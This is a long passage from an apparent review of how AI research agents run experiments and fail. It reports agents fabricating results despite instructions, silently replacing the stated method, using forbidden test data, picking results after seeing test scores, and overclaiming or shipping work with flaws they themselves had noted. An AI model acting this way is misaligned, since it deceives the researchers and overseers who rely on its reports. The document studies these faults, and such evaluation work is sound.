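Waiting for a new model without registering anything would not be enough, because the researcher could search again once it came out. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one setting that produced a hack. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, although some registries block near-duplicates. The median wait in the study was about ten days, which is short for a person but long for an agent that finishes a project in hours.

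The remedy also covers only the part of an experiment that a new language model changes, so it doesn't help an agent that trains a small network on a fixed dataset. In the running example, the agent could register its comparison and run it on the next model, but the 1,000 questions would be the same, so any advantage from having tuned the system to them would remain. If the gain disappeared, the agent would not know whether it had never been real or the stronger model no longer needed the help. For most computational experiments, a better substitute for data that don't yet exist is a test set that someone else withholds until the agent has submitted its final code and its rule for judging the result.

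## What goes wrong when agents carry out the plan

A withheld test set is useful only if the code an agent submits does what the plan describes. Suppose component B in the running example, which has the language model check each draft against the documents, is so slow that the run hits its time limit. The agent replaces the check with a quick test of whether the draft and the documents share enough words. The program now finishes and produces a full results table, but the experiment no longer tests the paper's claim, because the paper still describes B as a check by a language model.

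### Code that runs and code that is right

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents get a known experiment right from start to finish. It uses 461 experiments from 51 papers at two leading conferences in 2024. For each, the agent gets the research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A model judge compares the agent's work with the original, and a separate program checks whether the code runs.

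The models, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from late 2024 and early 2025. Their average score was 20.6 percent when a run only had to pass an integrity check, which looks for agents that opened the original paper or used made-up data. The score fell to 3.7 percent when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4 percent when the implementation also had to be correct, and to 0.2 percent, or three of 1,414 runs, when the code also had to run.

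The published percentages also show that a clean run is weak evidence of a correct experiment. Across all the models, 246 programs ran, but only 56 of them (23 percent) implemented the right experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 35 of 78, while none of the 54 programs that ran for Amazon's Nova Pro was correct. These figures probably understate what the models can do somewhat, because the time limit was tight and a judge that compares code with one published solution may reject a valid alternative.

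Kon and colleagues also sorted the failures by phase:

| Phase | Common failure | Share | Error message? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Variables missing or misclassified | 16% | No |
| Implementation | Essential components missing | 40% | No |
| Execution | Software environment set up wrongly | 29% | Yes |
| Execution | Faulty scripts or missing files | 24% | Usually |
| Conclusion | Conclusion missing or incomplete | 26% | No |
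| Conclusion | Results misinterpreted | 20% | No |

(The shares are probably of the failures within each phase, since they add up to more than 100 percent.) One typical omission was a set of standard techniques that make image recognition more robust. A network still trains without them, so the agent gets no sign that it is running a different experiment.

### Familiar tools and convenient datasets

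*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) shows in more detail how such faults arise. In the research agent it describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, while Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran most of the experiments. All three models date from 2025. Trehan and Chopra tried four ideas, and three failed.

One project used Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The agent kept installing an old, unmaintained version of the game, despite instructions to use another. When an unrelated error came up, it treated the replacement as the cause and switched back. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to training data, in which the old version is presumably much more common.

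A wrong default is more dangerous when it doesn't cause a crash. In another project, the agent loaded a dataset of harmful requests and assumed the dataset had the usual two columns, a prompt and a response. Part of each request was in a separate context field, which the agent at first ignored.

Agents also choose datasets for poor reasons. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies this and three other hidden faults using an invented task that no model could have seen in training. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and the research agent has to develop a method that predicts which sequences satisfy a hidden rule. The rule combines several conditions, such as exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

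They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which is the template-free version of Sakana AI's system. Both used their default models, except that o3-mini, from January 2025, wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2.

To test benchmark selection, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, and shuffled the list for every run. They listed each dataset with its best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Each system had to pick four.

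Agent Laboratory selected datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and took the first four on the list in 82 percent of those. The AI Scientist v2 named datasets in 350 of 1,000 plans, and 47 percent of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the previous scores, that share fell to 18 percent, about what random choice would give.

A reader of the finished paper could not tell that the order of a list had decided what the agent tested. The selection isn't quite cherry-picking, because a high previous score is harder to beat, so an agent looking for an easy win might have chosen the hard datasets instead.

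### Drift towards simpler code

Another of Trehan and Chopra's projects called for a tree search, which looks ahead through possible actions, inside a learned model of an unpredictable environment. The agent had to train the search and the model together. The search could handle only one situation at a time, but the training code supplied situations in batches, and after an hour the agent had completed less than 1 percent of the training steps. It then rewrote the training script around a standard method called actor-critic learning and dropped the tree search, although the project's name still referred to it.

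Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, a move away from the specified method towards something simpler and more familiar when the agent runs into difficulty. Feedback such as time-outs encourages this drift. When slow code times out, the agent tends to treat the time-out as a bug, and simplifying the method is often the quickest way to fix it. Researchers also simplify their methods, but they are expected to revise their claims to match.

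Besides time limits, having to fit a complex method into a single file caused problems in the Hanabi project. The agent wrote a skeleton with the heavy computation behind an optional setting and added a note that the program was not expected to play well.

In the tree-search project, the system's own evaluation agent noticed the substitution and warned that the name could mislead. It also found that the experiment could not have settled the question. The test was a simple grid game in which both the new method and the baseline had a catastrophe rate of zero, so it could not show which was better. The experiment also used only one seed. Following the plan faithfully would not have helped much, because the planned test was too easy.

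### Broken baselines and substitute data

The last of the three failures came from a faulty baseline. The idea was to change how Dreamer learns from images. Dreamer is a well-known system that learns by imagining the results of its actions. The instructions mentioned modern practice, so the agent rewrote Dreamer in PyTorch, a newer software library than the original used. The rewritten version passed zeros in place of the real rewards, so the part of the system that judges actions had nothing to learn from. In the new method, a single command also stopped the new training signal from reaching the model.

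The agent tested the hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95 percent below its established level. Such a comparison is useless whichever method wins. In the running example, the original system answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, so a broken copy that scored 95 percent lower would answer 35. A new system that answered 200 would score almost six times as high as the copy but far below the original. Comparing the baseline's score with the published one before running anything else would reveal the problem.

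Problems with the data can be as hard to notice as problems with the baseline. To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels, either in all the data or only in the validation and test sets. A method without access to the test labels should then score at most about 80 or 70 percent, so a clearly higher score suggests leakage.

The researchers found no leakage in any of the 40 runs, 20 from each system. But in seven runs, the system had used only part of the data or generated its own dataset, and some of the papers did not mention this. In one case, according to the log, the agent had made the synthetic data for faster training or prototyping, but then reported the result as if it came from the real benchmark.

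Four of the seven runs scored between 97 and 100 percent, which was obviously impossible on the real data. The other three scored 66, 71 and 80.3 percent, close enough to the limits that the scores alone would not have looked very suspicious. The test could also miss leakage in a weak method. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 54 percent on a task where guessing scores 50, and a method that poor could use some test data without coming near the limit.

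Agents that substitute data can end up inventing results. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, carried out experiments on ten research tasks and reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data on eight of them. In the logs, this often began with an ordinary failure, such as a runtime error or a missing package. The agent then generated simulated results instead and carried on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate results.

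Human reviewers caught some cases by spotting implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. A model judge that could also read the code and logs found more. With only ten tasks, the true rate could be between about 44 and 97 percent.

Chen and colleagues also ran The AI Scientist v2 on the same tasks, using o4-mini from April 2025. Almost all its papers contained faked results and described methods that the code did not implement. Human annotators confirmed these faults, so the counts are better evidence than the two judges' quality scores, which ranked the systems in opposite orders on soundness. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave The AI Scientist v2 5.0 out of 10 and Chen's own system 2.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them 2.4 and 5.6.

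### Choosing what to report

Even when every run is genuine, the agent decides which numbers go into the paper. To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy weights each answer by the number of different shapes in the sequence, so a correct answer on a sequence with four shapes counts four times as much as a correct answer on a sequence with one. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours. The researchers then mislabelled 30 percent of the test sequences that had all four shapes, or all four colours, which made one metric lower than the other. A system that reported only the higher metric would be choosing it based on the result.

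Neither system did this consistently. Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended mainly on the order of its instructions. When the researchers listed the shape metric first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when that score was the lower of the two. When they listed the colour metric first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, such as training loss. The researchers saw no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a paper that leaves out the planned metric doesn't answer the question the experiment was meant to address.

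Post-hoc selection was the clearest fault. In both systems, a language model decides which candidate experiment to take forward, and it sees the scores on the training, validation and test data. It should use only the validation scores. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on all three sets of data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A selector that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before:

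| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of this shift is defensible, because a candidate that does well in validation and very badly on the test may have a bug, and a careful researcher would hesitate to pick it. But this can't justify picking the candidate with the worst validation score, as The AI Scientist v2 did in almost half of its 200 trials. Its reported scores will then be too high, for the same reason that the best score among twenty equally good variants is too high.

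The paper an agent writes can overstate the results further. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents declared success despite clear failures, partly because the evaluation relied on the coding agent's reports rather than the raw logs. Drafts also described ordinary work as the first of its kind, and people had to tone them down.

Their one successful project found that a proposed method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, does not work. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author. The experiment involved sampling and analysing answers from existing models. There was no complex system to build or train, which left less room for drift. Even so, a person had to notice that some of the output was degenerate.

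### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues also measured how visible their four faults are to somebody checking the work. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify them. These are the shares it classified correctly:

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
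| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance with the paper alone. Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers built the test. Leakage did not occur naturally, so they planted it by editing the code and logs, which means the papers probably contained no trace of it. This is realistic, though, because an agent that leaks test data by accident won't mention it either.

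The auditor was still unreliable, even with the logs and code. It flagged 30 percent of the projects that did not have the fault it was checking for. If one project in ten had a given fault, about 22 percent of the projects flagged for it would actually have it.

### Which faults persist in 2026

All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The broadest evidence on newer models is in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Eight agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and with Sonnet 5, each attempted 100 tasks based mostly on recent papers in seven scientific fields. A judge agent searched the files from every run for 45 kinds of fault. Its agreement with human experts was 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

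Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, ran six agents on 50 tasks in mathematics and machine learning, and their detector found violations of research integrity in 299 of 300 runs. Misreported work and inflated contributions made up 57.6 percent of what it found. In the table, the 2026 figure for test data comes from this study and the others from Fei and colleagues:

| Fault | Models from 2025 or earlier | Agents tested in 2026 |
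| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up and runtime errors | 83% of EXP-Bench programs checked did not run | 7.9% of all faults found |
| Invented results | 8 of 10 MLR-Bench tasks | 3% of runs with Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, 36% with Qwen3.7-Max |
| Code that differs from the stated method | Almost all papers by The AI Scientist v2 on MLR-Bench | 72% of runs |
| Using test data or gaming the scoring | None found in Luo's 40 runs | 88% of runs on data-science competitions |
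| Overclaiming or hiding negative results | Seen by Trehan and Chopra but not counted | 78% of runs |

The studies used different tasks and definitions, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Engineering failures have become rarer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also found that current agents can do the engineering but lack judgment and drift from their instructions. Invented results have become rare in the strongest models, but not in all models, and ResearchArena also found wide gaps between agents.

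Agents still make errors that produce no error message. Fei and colleagues found unsupported claims at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. Even Opus 4.8, which had the fewest faults overall, had about 14 per run, compared with 18 for Qwen3.7-Max, which had the most.

The newer figure for test data shows that an instruction not to use test data gives little protection when an agent is working towards a score. It doesn't show that newer agents cheat more, because the two experiments were set up differently. Siow and colleagues left the test files in a folder the agents could open and told them not to use the files in developing their methods. The 2025 experiment could detect leakage only when it pushed a score past the limit.

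The most common fault in Fei and colleagues' study, found in 82.5 percent of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. The runs had fixed budgets, so some agents may have run short of time, but in at least one case the repair would have been easy. An agent compared a simple model for forecasting the energy used in heating and cooling with an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. The LSTM explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60 percent was typical. In its own review, the agent called the LSTM baseline "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a baseline forecast that repeats the last value. It did neither, and opened the abstract by claiming that the simple model had beaten the LSTM by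 22.4 percent.

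## Choosing the next experiment and revising the hypothesis

Repairing the LSTM baseline was an obvious next step. The choice is usually harder, because an agent has many possible experiments and can run only a few. One sensible rule is for the agent to run the experiment from which it expects to learn the most about which explanation is true.

### Expected information gain

Suppose the agent in the running example has only its first two scores, 70 for the original system and 76 for the new one. It considers two explanations equally likely: either the method works, or the extra compute produced the whole gain. Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty in bits:

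H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the explanations, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely explanations give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

EIG = H(θ) − Σ P(y) H(θ | y)

Here θ is the unknown explanation, and the sum runs over the possible results y. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) notes.

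The agent could give the original system the same compute as the new one. It expects the new system to stay ahead with probability 0.9 if the method works, and 0.1 if compute explains the gain. Either result would leave the agent 90 percent sure of one explanation. Entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the experiment would provide 0.53 bits of information.

Or the agent could compare the two systems on another benchmark without matching compute. The new system should win with probability 0.9 if the method works and 0.8 if extra compute explains the gain, because the extra compute would help on this benchmark too.

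| Next experiment | Belief in the method if the new system wins | If it does not | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same benchmark, matched compute | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Another benchmark, compute not matched | 53% | 33% | 0.014 bits |

Excluding tuning, the control also takes slightly fewer model calls than another benchmark of the same size (4,000 compared with 4,300). The agent would need to run at least 37 such benchmarks to learn as much as it would from the control.

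The agent should recalculate the expected information gain after every result. Once it is 90 percent sure, an independent repeat of the control would gain only 0.21 bits. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that always choosing the largest immediate gain can be a mistake, because some informative experiments need an uninformative step first. For example, the agent may have to label the right document for each question before it can measure the search.

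These calculations depend on probabilities that the agent has to supply, and in Kanke's study agents were poor at forecasting their own experiments. But the ranking in the table is fairly robust. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the control would still gain eight times as much as the extra benchmark. Overlooking the true explanation does more harm than misjudging the probabilities. If data leakage produced the improvement and the agent hadn't considered it, the new system would probably stay ahead in the control, and the agent would become 90 percent sure of a method that doesn't work.

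### Climbing a score

Many research agents instead run whatever might score highest. A common version of this rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero. The rule is good for choosing settings, but an agent that follows it would never run the compute-matched control, because the control can't raise the new system's score above 76. The agent would try more documents or new wording for the instructions, and could reach 78 without learning why.

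Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BayesEvolve*, criticise agents that rely on an archive of high-scoring candidates. Their system turns past results into explicit predictions with uncertainties, and it needed fewer trials than archive-based agents on a set of artificial optimisation problems. These predictions are about how good a candidate is, so the system searches for better candidates more efficiently but doesn't test explanations.

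Either rule works only if the agent uses its results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) tested this by giving models randomised feedback, which should make their later choices worse if they rely on it. Using five datasets on altering genes and three on properties of molecules, the study concluded that the open and proprietary models it tested, which are now old, did not use experimental feedback to choose experiments.

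### Missing null hypotheses

In the example, the rival explanation is that the method adds nothing beyond the effect of its compute. This is a null hypothesis, a claim that something has no effect. An agent that never considers this explanation has no reason to run the control.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of papers from this collection and asked for hypotheses. They used a classifier to detect explicit claims of no effect, no relationship or no difference. Human authors seldom made such claims, and every model, including two research agents designed to search the web, made them even less often.

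Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from the literature, since scientists tend to publish only positive findings. That is plausible, but the comparison somewhat favours the humans. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, so some scientists may have written "no effect" after finding none. The models were given no results, and nobody asked them for a null hypothesis. The finding is therefore about what models do by default, and a research agent's instructions could require a null hypothesis for every claim.

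### The 25,000-run study

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents handle evidence. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Four domains mainly required following a procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. One, planning a chemical synthesis, required strategy. The other three required forming and testing hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

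The models were GPT-4o from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B from 2025. Each ran in two scaffolds, which are programs that prompt a model, pass on its tool calls and return the results. One scaffold prompted the model to write out its reasoning between actions, and the other only handled tool calls. The agents did well on closely guided procedures, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 percent on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks.

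To study the reasoning, the team took about 620 traces (the written records of what an agent thought and did) from the scaffold that prompted agents for reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, then linked related steps, for instance where evidence contradicted a hypothesis. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns, such as evidence with no link to any later step, which counted as ignored.

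| Pattern found in a trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

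One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer, then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. Another simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule, saw that it didn't match the real one, and wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted that ester as its final answer.

The headline figures are easy to misread. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if the agent left even one result unused, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to fail. This may be why Claude, the best of the three models, did worst on this measure. The 26 percent is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* instead describes it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence. Unresolved contradictions are a more direct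 sign of trouble. They occurred in 23 percent of Claude's traces, 24 percent of GPT-4o's and 8 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's.

The model's labelling may also introduce errors. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 percent of its labels and links. But the model processed each trace in short, overlapping stretches, so it may have missed links between a result and a much later step. In those cases, the result would wrongly count as ignored.

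Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what determines success. They measured each model's reasoning ability in each domain with separate test questions, then fitted a statistical model to the outcomes. Reasoning ability, which they treat as the base model's contribution, accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance. The task's domain and difficulty accounted for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.

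The study concludes that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agent's reasoning and that training has to target it. The 1.5 percent share for scaffolds is weak support for this, because it comes from comparing two simple scaffolds that give the agent the same tools, while the share for models comes from comparing three very different models. With three similar models and two very different scaffolds, the shares could have been reversed.

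Another of their experiments is better evidence. They started agents partway through a task, with the first steps of a successful run already in the history. One or two good steps improved results on the procedural tasks. On the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, so the failures there evidently don't come from a bad start.

### Whether a trace shows what a model believes

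A model's written reasoning might not reflect how it reached its answer. In an interview with Science News, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compared reasoning models to someone making exercise noises over the phone to a fitness trainer. His evidence includes models that gave correct answers even after training on nonsensical reasoning steps.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which was also in the 25,000-run study. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer while the model was still reasoning. Another language model tried to predict the answer from the reasoning text alone.

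On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probe and from the text both began near chance and improved gradually. The difference between their rates of improvement, where 0 means no difference, was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B. So the text follows the model's internal answer more closely on hard problems, though less closely for GPT-OSS-120B than for DeepSeek-R1.

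When a model wrote that it was backtracking or had realised something, the probe nearly always showed a large change of belief somewhere in the same response, so a written revision is probably genuine. The absence of a written revision is less informative, because the model may have changed its answer without saying so. The 71 percent in the table may be too high for that reason. These results all come from multiple-choice questions, and an agent that runs experiments for hours may behave differently.

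### Right answers by wrong mechanisms

Another approach is to compare an agent's claims with its own data. *Position* (Eulig, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, does this for 28 runs of a physics task. Each agent had to use a simulator of a light detector buried in ice to find out whether photon arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of the runs, and two Gemini 2.5 models did the other eight.

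In four of the 20 runs and three of the eight, the agent's result held up on the data it presented, but that data contradicted the physics the agent used to explain the result. Three of these agents made the same mistake. They measured what share of the photons arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event. At 10 metres the share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

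The real cause was that electron events had about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretched the total duration and most of the light fell within its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the order reversed, and the share of light inside the window was 17 percent for electrons and 37 percent for muons. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had about four photons, the agents' own measure no longer separated them.

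An agent that rejected one false claim could still make another. Eulig gave five agents background information with a false statement about electrons, and all five rejected it after seeing the data. One of them then defended a different measure by claiming that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table showed 6.7. Prompting agents to challenge their conclusions worked for Claude, which made no such errors in five runs, but the two Gemini runs with that prompt each had one.

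Eulig proposes a low-effort test of an agent's explanation. The explanation is used to predict the result in a setting the agent did not use to support it, and then that setting is run. In the running example, if component A works by finding missing documents, it should add almost nothing on questions where the original search already found the right document. The agent can check this from scores it already has.

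The check identified four of the seven cases, and recalculating with the correct measure identified the other three. But Eulig designed both methods after classifying the runs, and no one else classified them. Passing the check also doesn't prove an explanation, since a wrong one can still lead to correct predictions in the settings tested.

### Updating beliefs as evidence accumulates

Some systems make the agent's beliefs explicit. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes one that searches a dataset for surprising findings. A language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is before and after it is given the test result, and the system rewards large changes in the estimate. This reward is similar to information gain, but is measured after the experiment.

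AutoDiscovery's developers found that the model could not reliably combine old and new evidence. When they gave it 25 facts for a hypothesis and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had held no strong belief before. Applying Bayes' rule outside the model gave 0.74. Agents that ignore new evidence make the opposite error. The difference may be because AutoDiscovery shows the model the evidence and prompts it for a belief, while an agent in a long project has to reconsider without being prompted.

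The original system also had no memory of its earlier findings. If it found that income predicts education in one group, a similar result in a second group would count as equally surprising. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its initial belief. The number of surprises per run of 200 hypotheses then fell from 85 to 53.

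Experts in neuroscience and social science confirmed the problem but found it less common. They judged that earlier findings would have informed 30 percent of the supposed surprises in neuroscience and 25 percent in social science.

Rewarding only the remaining surprises did not change how many the system found, so Agarwal and colleagues also had to change how it chose hypotheses. The new version skips hypotheses that earlier findings largely settle, favours those unlike anything tested, and removes near-duplicates. It found 31 percent more surprises than the original, or about 41 per run of 500. Adding just duplicate removal to the original system achieved about half of that gain.

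Surprise is still a risky target, since a bug or a gap in the model's knowledge can also make a result surprising. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the new version may also avoid hypotheses that deserve a second test. Agents already tend to abandon hypotheses too early.

### Discovering hidden rules

A model tested on real science may already know the answer from its training. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) avoided this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* by inventing five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules that differ from Earth's, and three to six instruments.

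The agent Albert divides the work among several roles. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores rose considerably with newer models, especially in the six months before the June 2026 report.

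These scores overstate the models' performance, because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world. A model that solved a world in 30 percent of its runs would have a 66 percent chance of a perfect score there. The scoring also did not penalize invented rules, so an agent that found three rules and made up two would score the same as one that found three and made up none.

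Later tests also show that finding the rules is a large part of the difficulty. In *Witness* (2026), a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules, the best of 18 models solved 24 percent of the levels in the private test. On another set, which measures efficiency relative to people, telling Claude Opus 5 the rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8. A much smaller model gained only 2.1 points, so it could not use the rules it was given. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) similarly found that agents learned the rules of unfamiliar games but struggled to turn them into a strategy. The best human players still beat the best agent.

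Stronger models are therefore better at discovering rules, and in the 25,000-run study Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs about twice as often as the older GPT-4o when evidence refuted them. But the scaffold may matter more than that study suggests. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes its current theory of a game as a program, checks the program against everything it has observed, and uses it to choose what to try next. An observation that contradicts the theory shows up as a failed check, much like an error message. The agent solved all 21 public games in a benchmark of hidden rules this way, with fewer failed attempts.

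## From working code to an answered research question

In a game with hidden rules, the agent at least finds out when it has won, but with an open research question it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer and whether it has found one. Measuring that ability means giving an agent such a question, letting it work until it has finished a paper, and having somebody judge the paper.

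Conference referees assessed The AI Scientist's papers, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to distrust referees' verdicts. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, which is post-hoc selection applied to whole projects.

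### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. The agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer on the web or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asks whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that researchers can control by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data without retraining. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this loss without seeing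 the correct answers, and that stays silent when the data change without reducing accuracy.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for graphics processors, and full access to the web. Each could start subagents (copies of the model with their own instructions), including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Each could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The team added the sixth day because both agents had submitted drafts that fell short of their own standard. The team also patched a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but nobody helped with the research.

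These are the graders' scores:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents handled the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

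### Ideas dropped after weak tests

The Personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. After five hours it had basic positive results with one method, so it dropped the other two. The team had seen this haste in pilot runs and had set a 48-hour minimum before an agent could start writing. However, a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

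The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It had mostly tested them on artificial changes to real data. It then argued in a paper that a TabPFN model's internal workings contain no useful warning signal.

A small test can lead an agent to discard a method that works. Suppose the agent in the running example compares its new system with the original on 50 questions instead of 1,000. If the new system corrects 10 percent of the answers and spoils 4 percent, as before, its true gain is six percentage points, but the result will be statistically significant only about one time in five. An agent that treats every insignificant result as a refutation will discard the method the other four times. If it has six equally good ideas, it will discard all six about a quarter of the time.

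Both agents also started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so as the weak tests eliminated ideas, the less interesting ones remained. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

The TabPFN agent may still have been right to reject its ideas. The grader, Viet Nguyen, wrote that in his experience the signals it tried don't work. He objected to the conclusion because a few failed attempts don't show that no signal exists. The paper also reported that an alarm cannot detect a change in which the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers differ. No alarm without access to the correct answers could detect such a change, so there was little need for an experiment to show it.

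The agent proposed a simple alarm based on how confident the model is in its predictions. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.60 on real ones. It beat two existing methods on the artificial data, but the agent had written its own version of at least one of them, although the original code was public. The alarm may have won only because that version was worse than the original. Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original.

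The main metric in the Personas paper counted words typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness. But the agent had trained the models on text typical of that trait, so a model could score well by learning only the vocabulary. Africa also thought the agent had picked the five traits by hand, and wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices."

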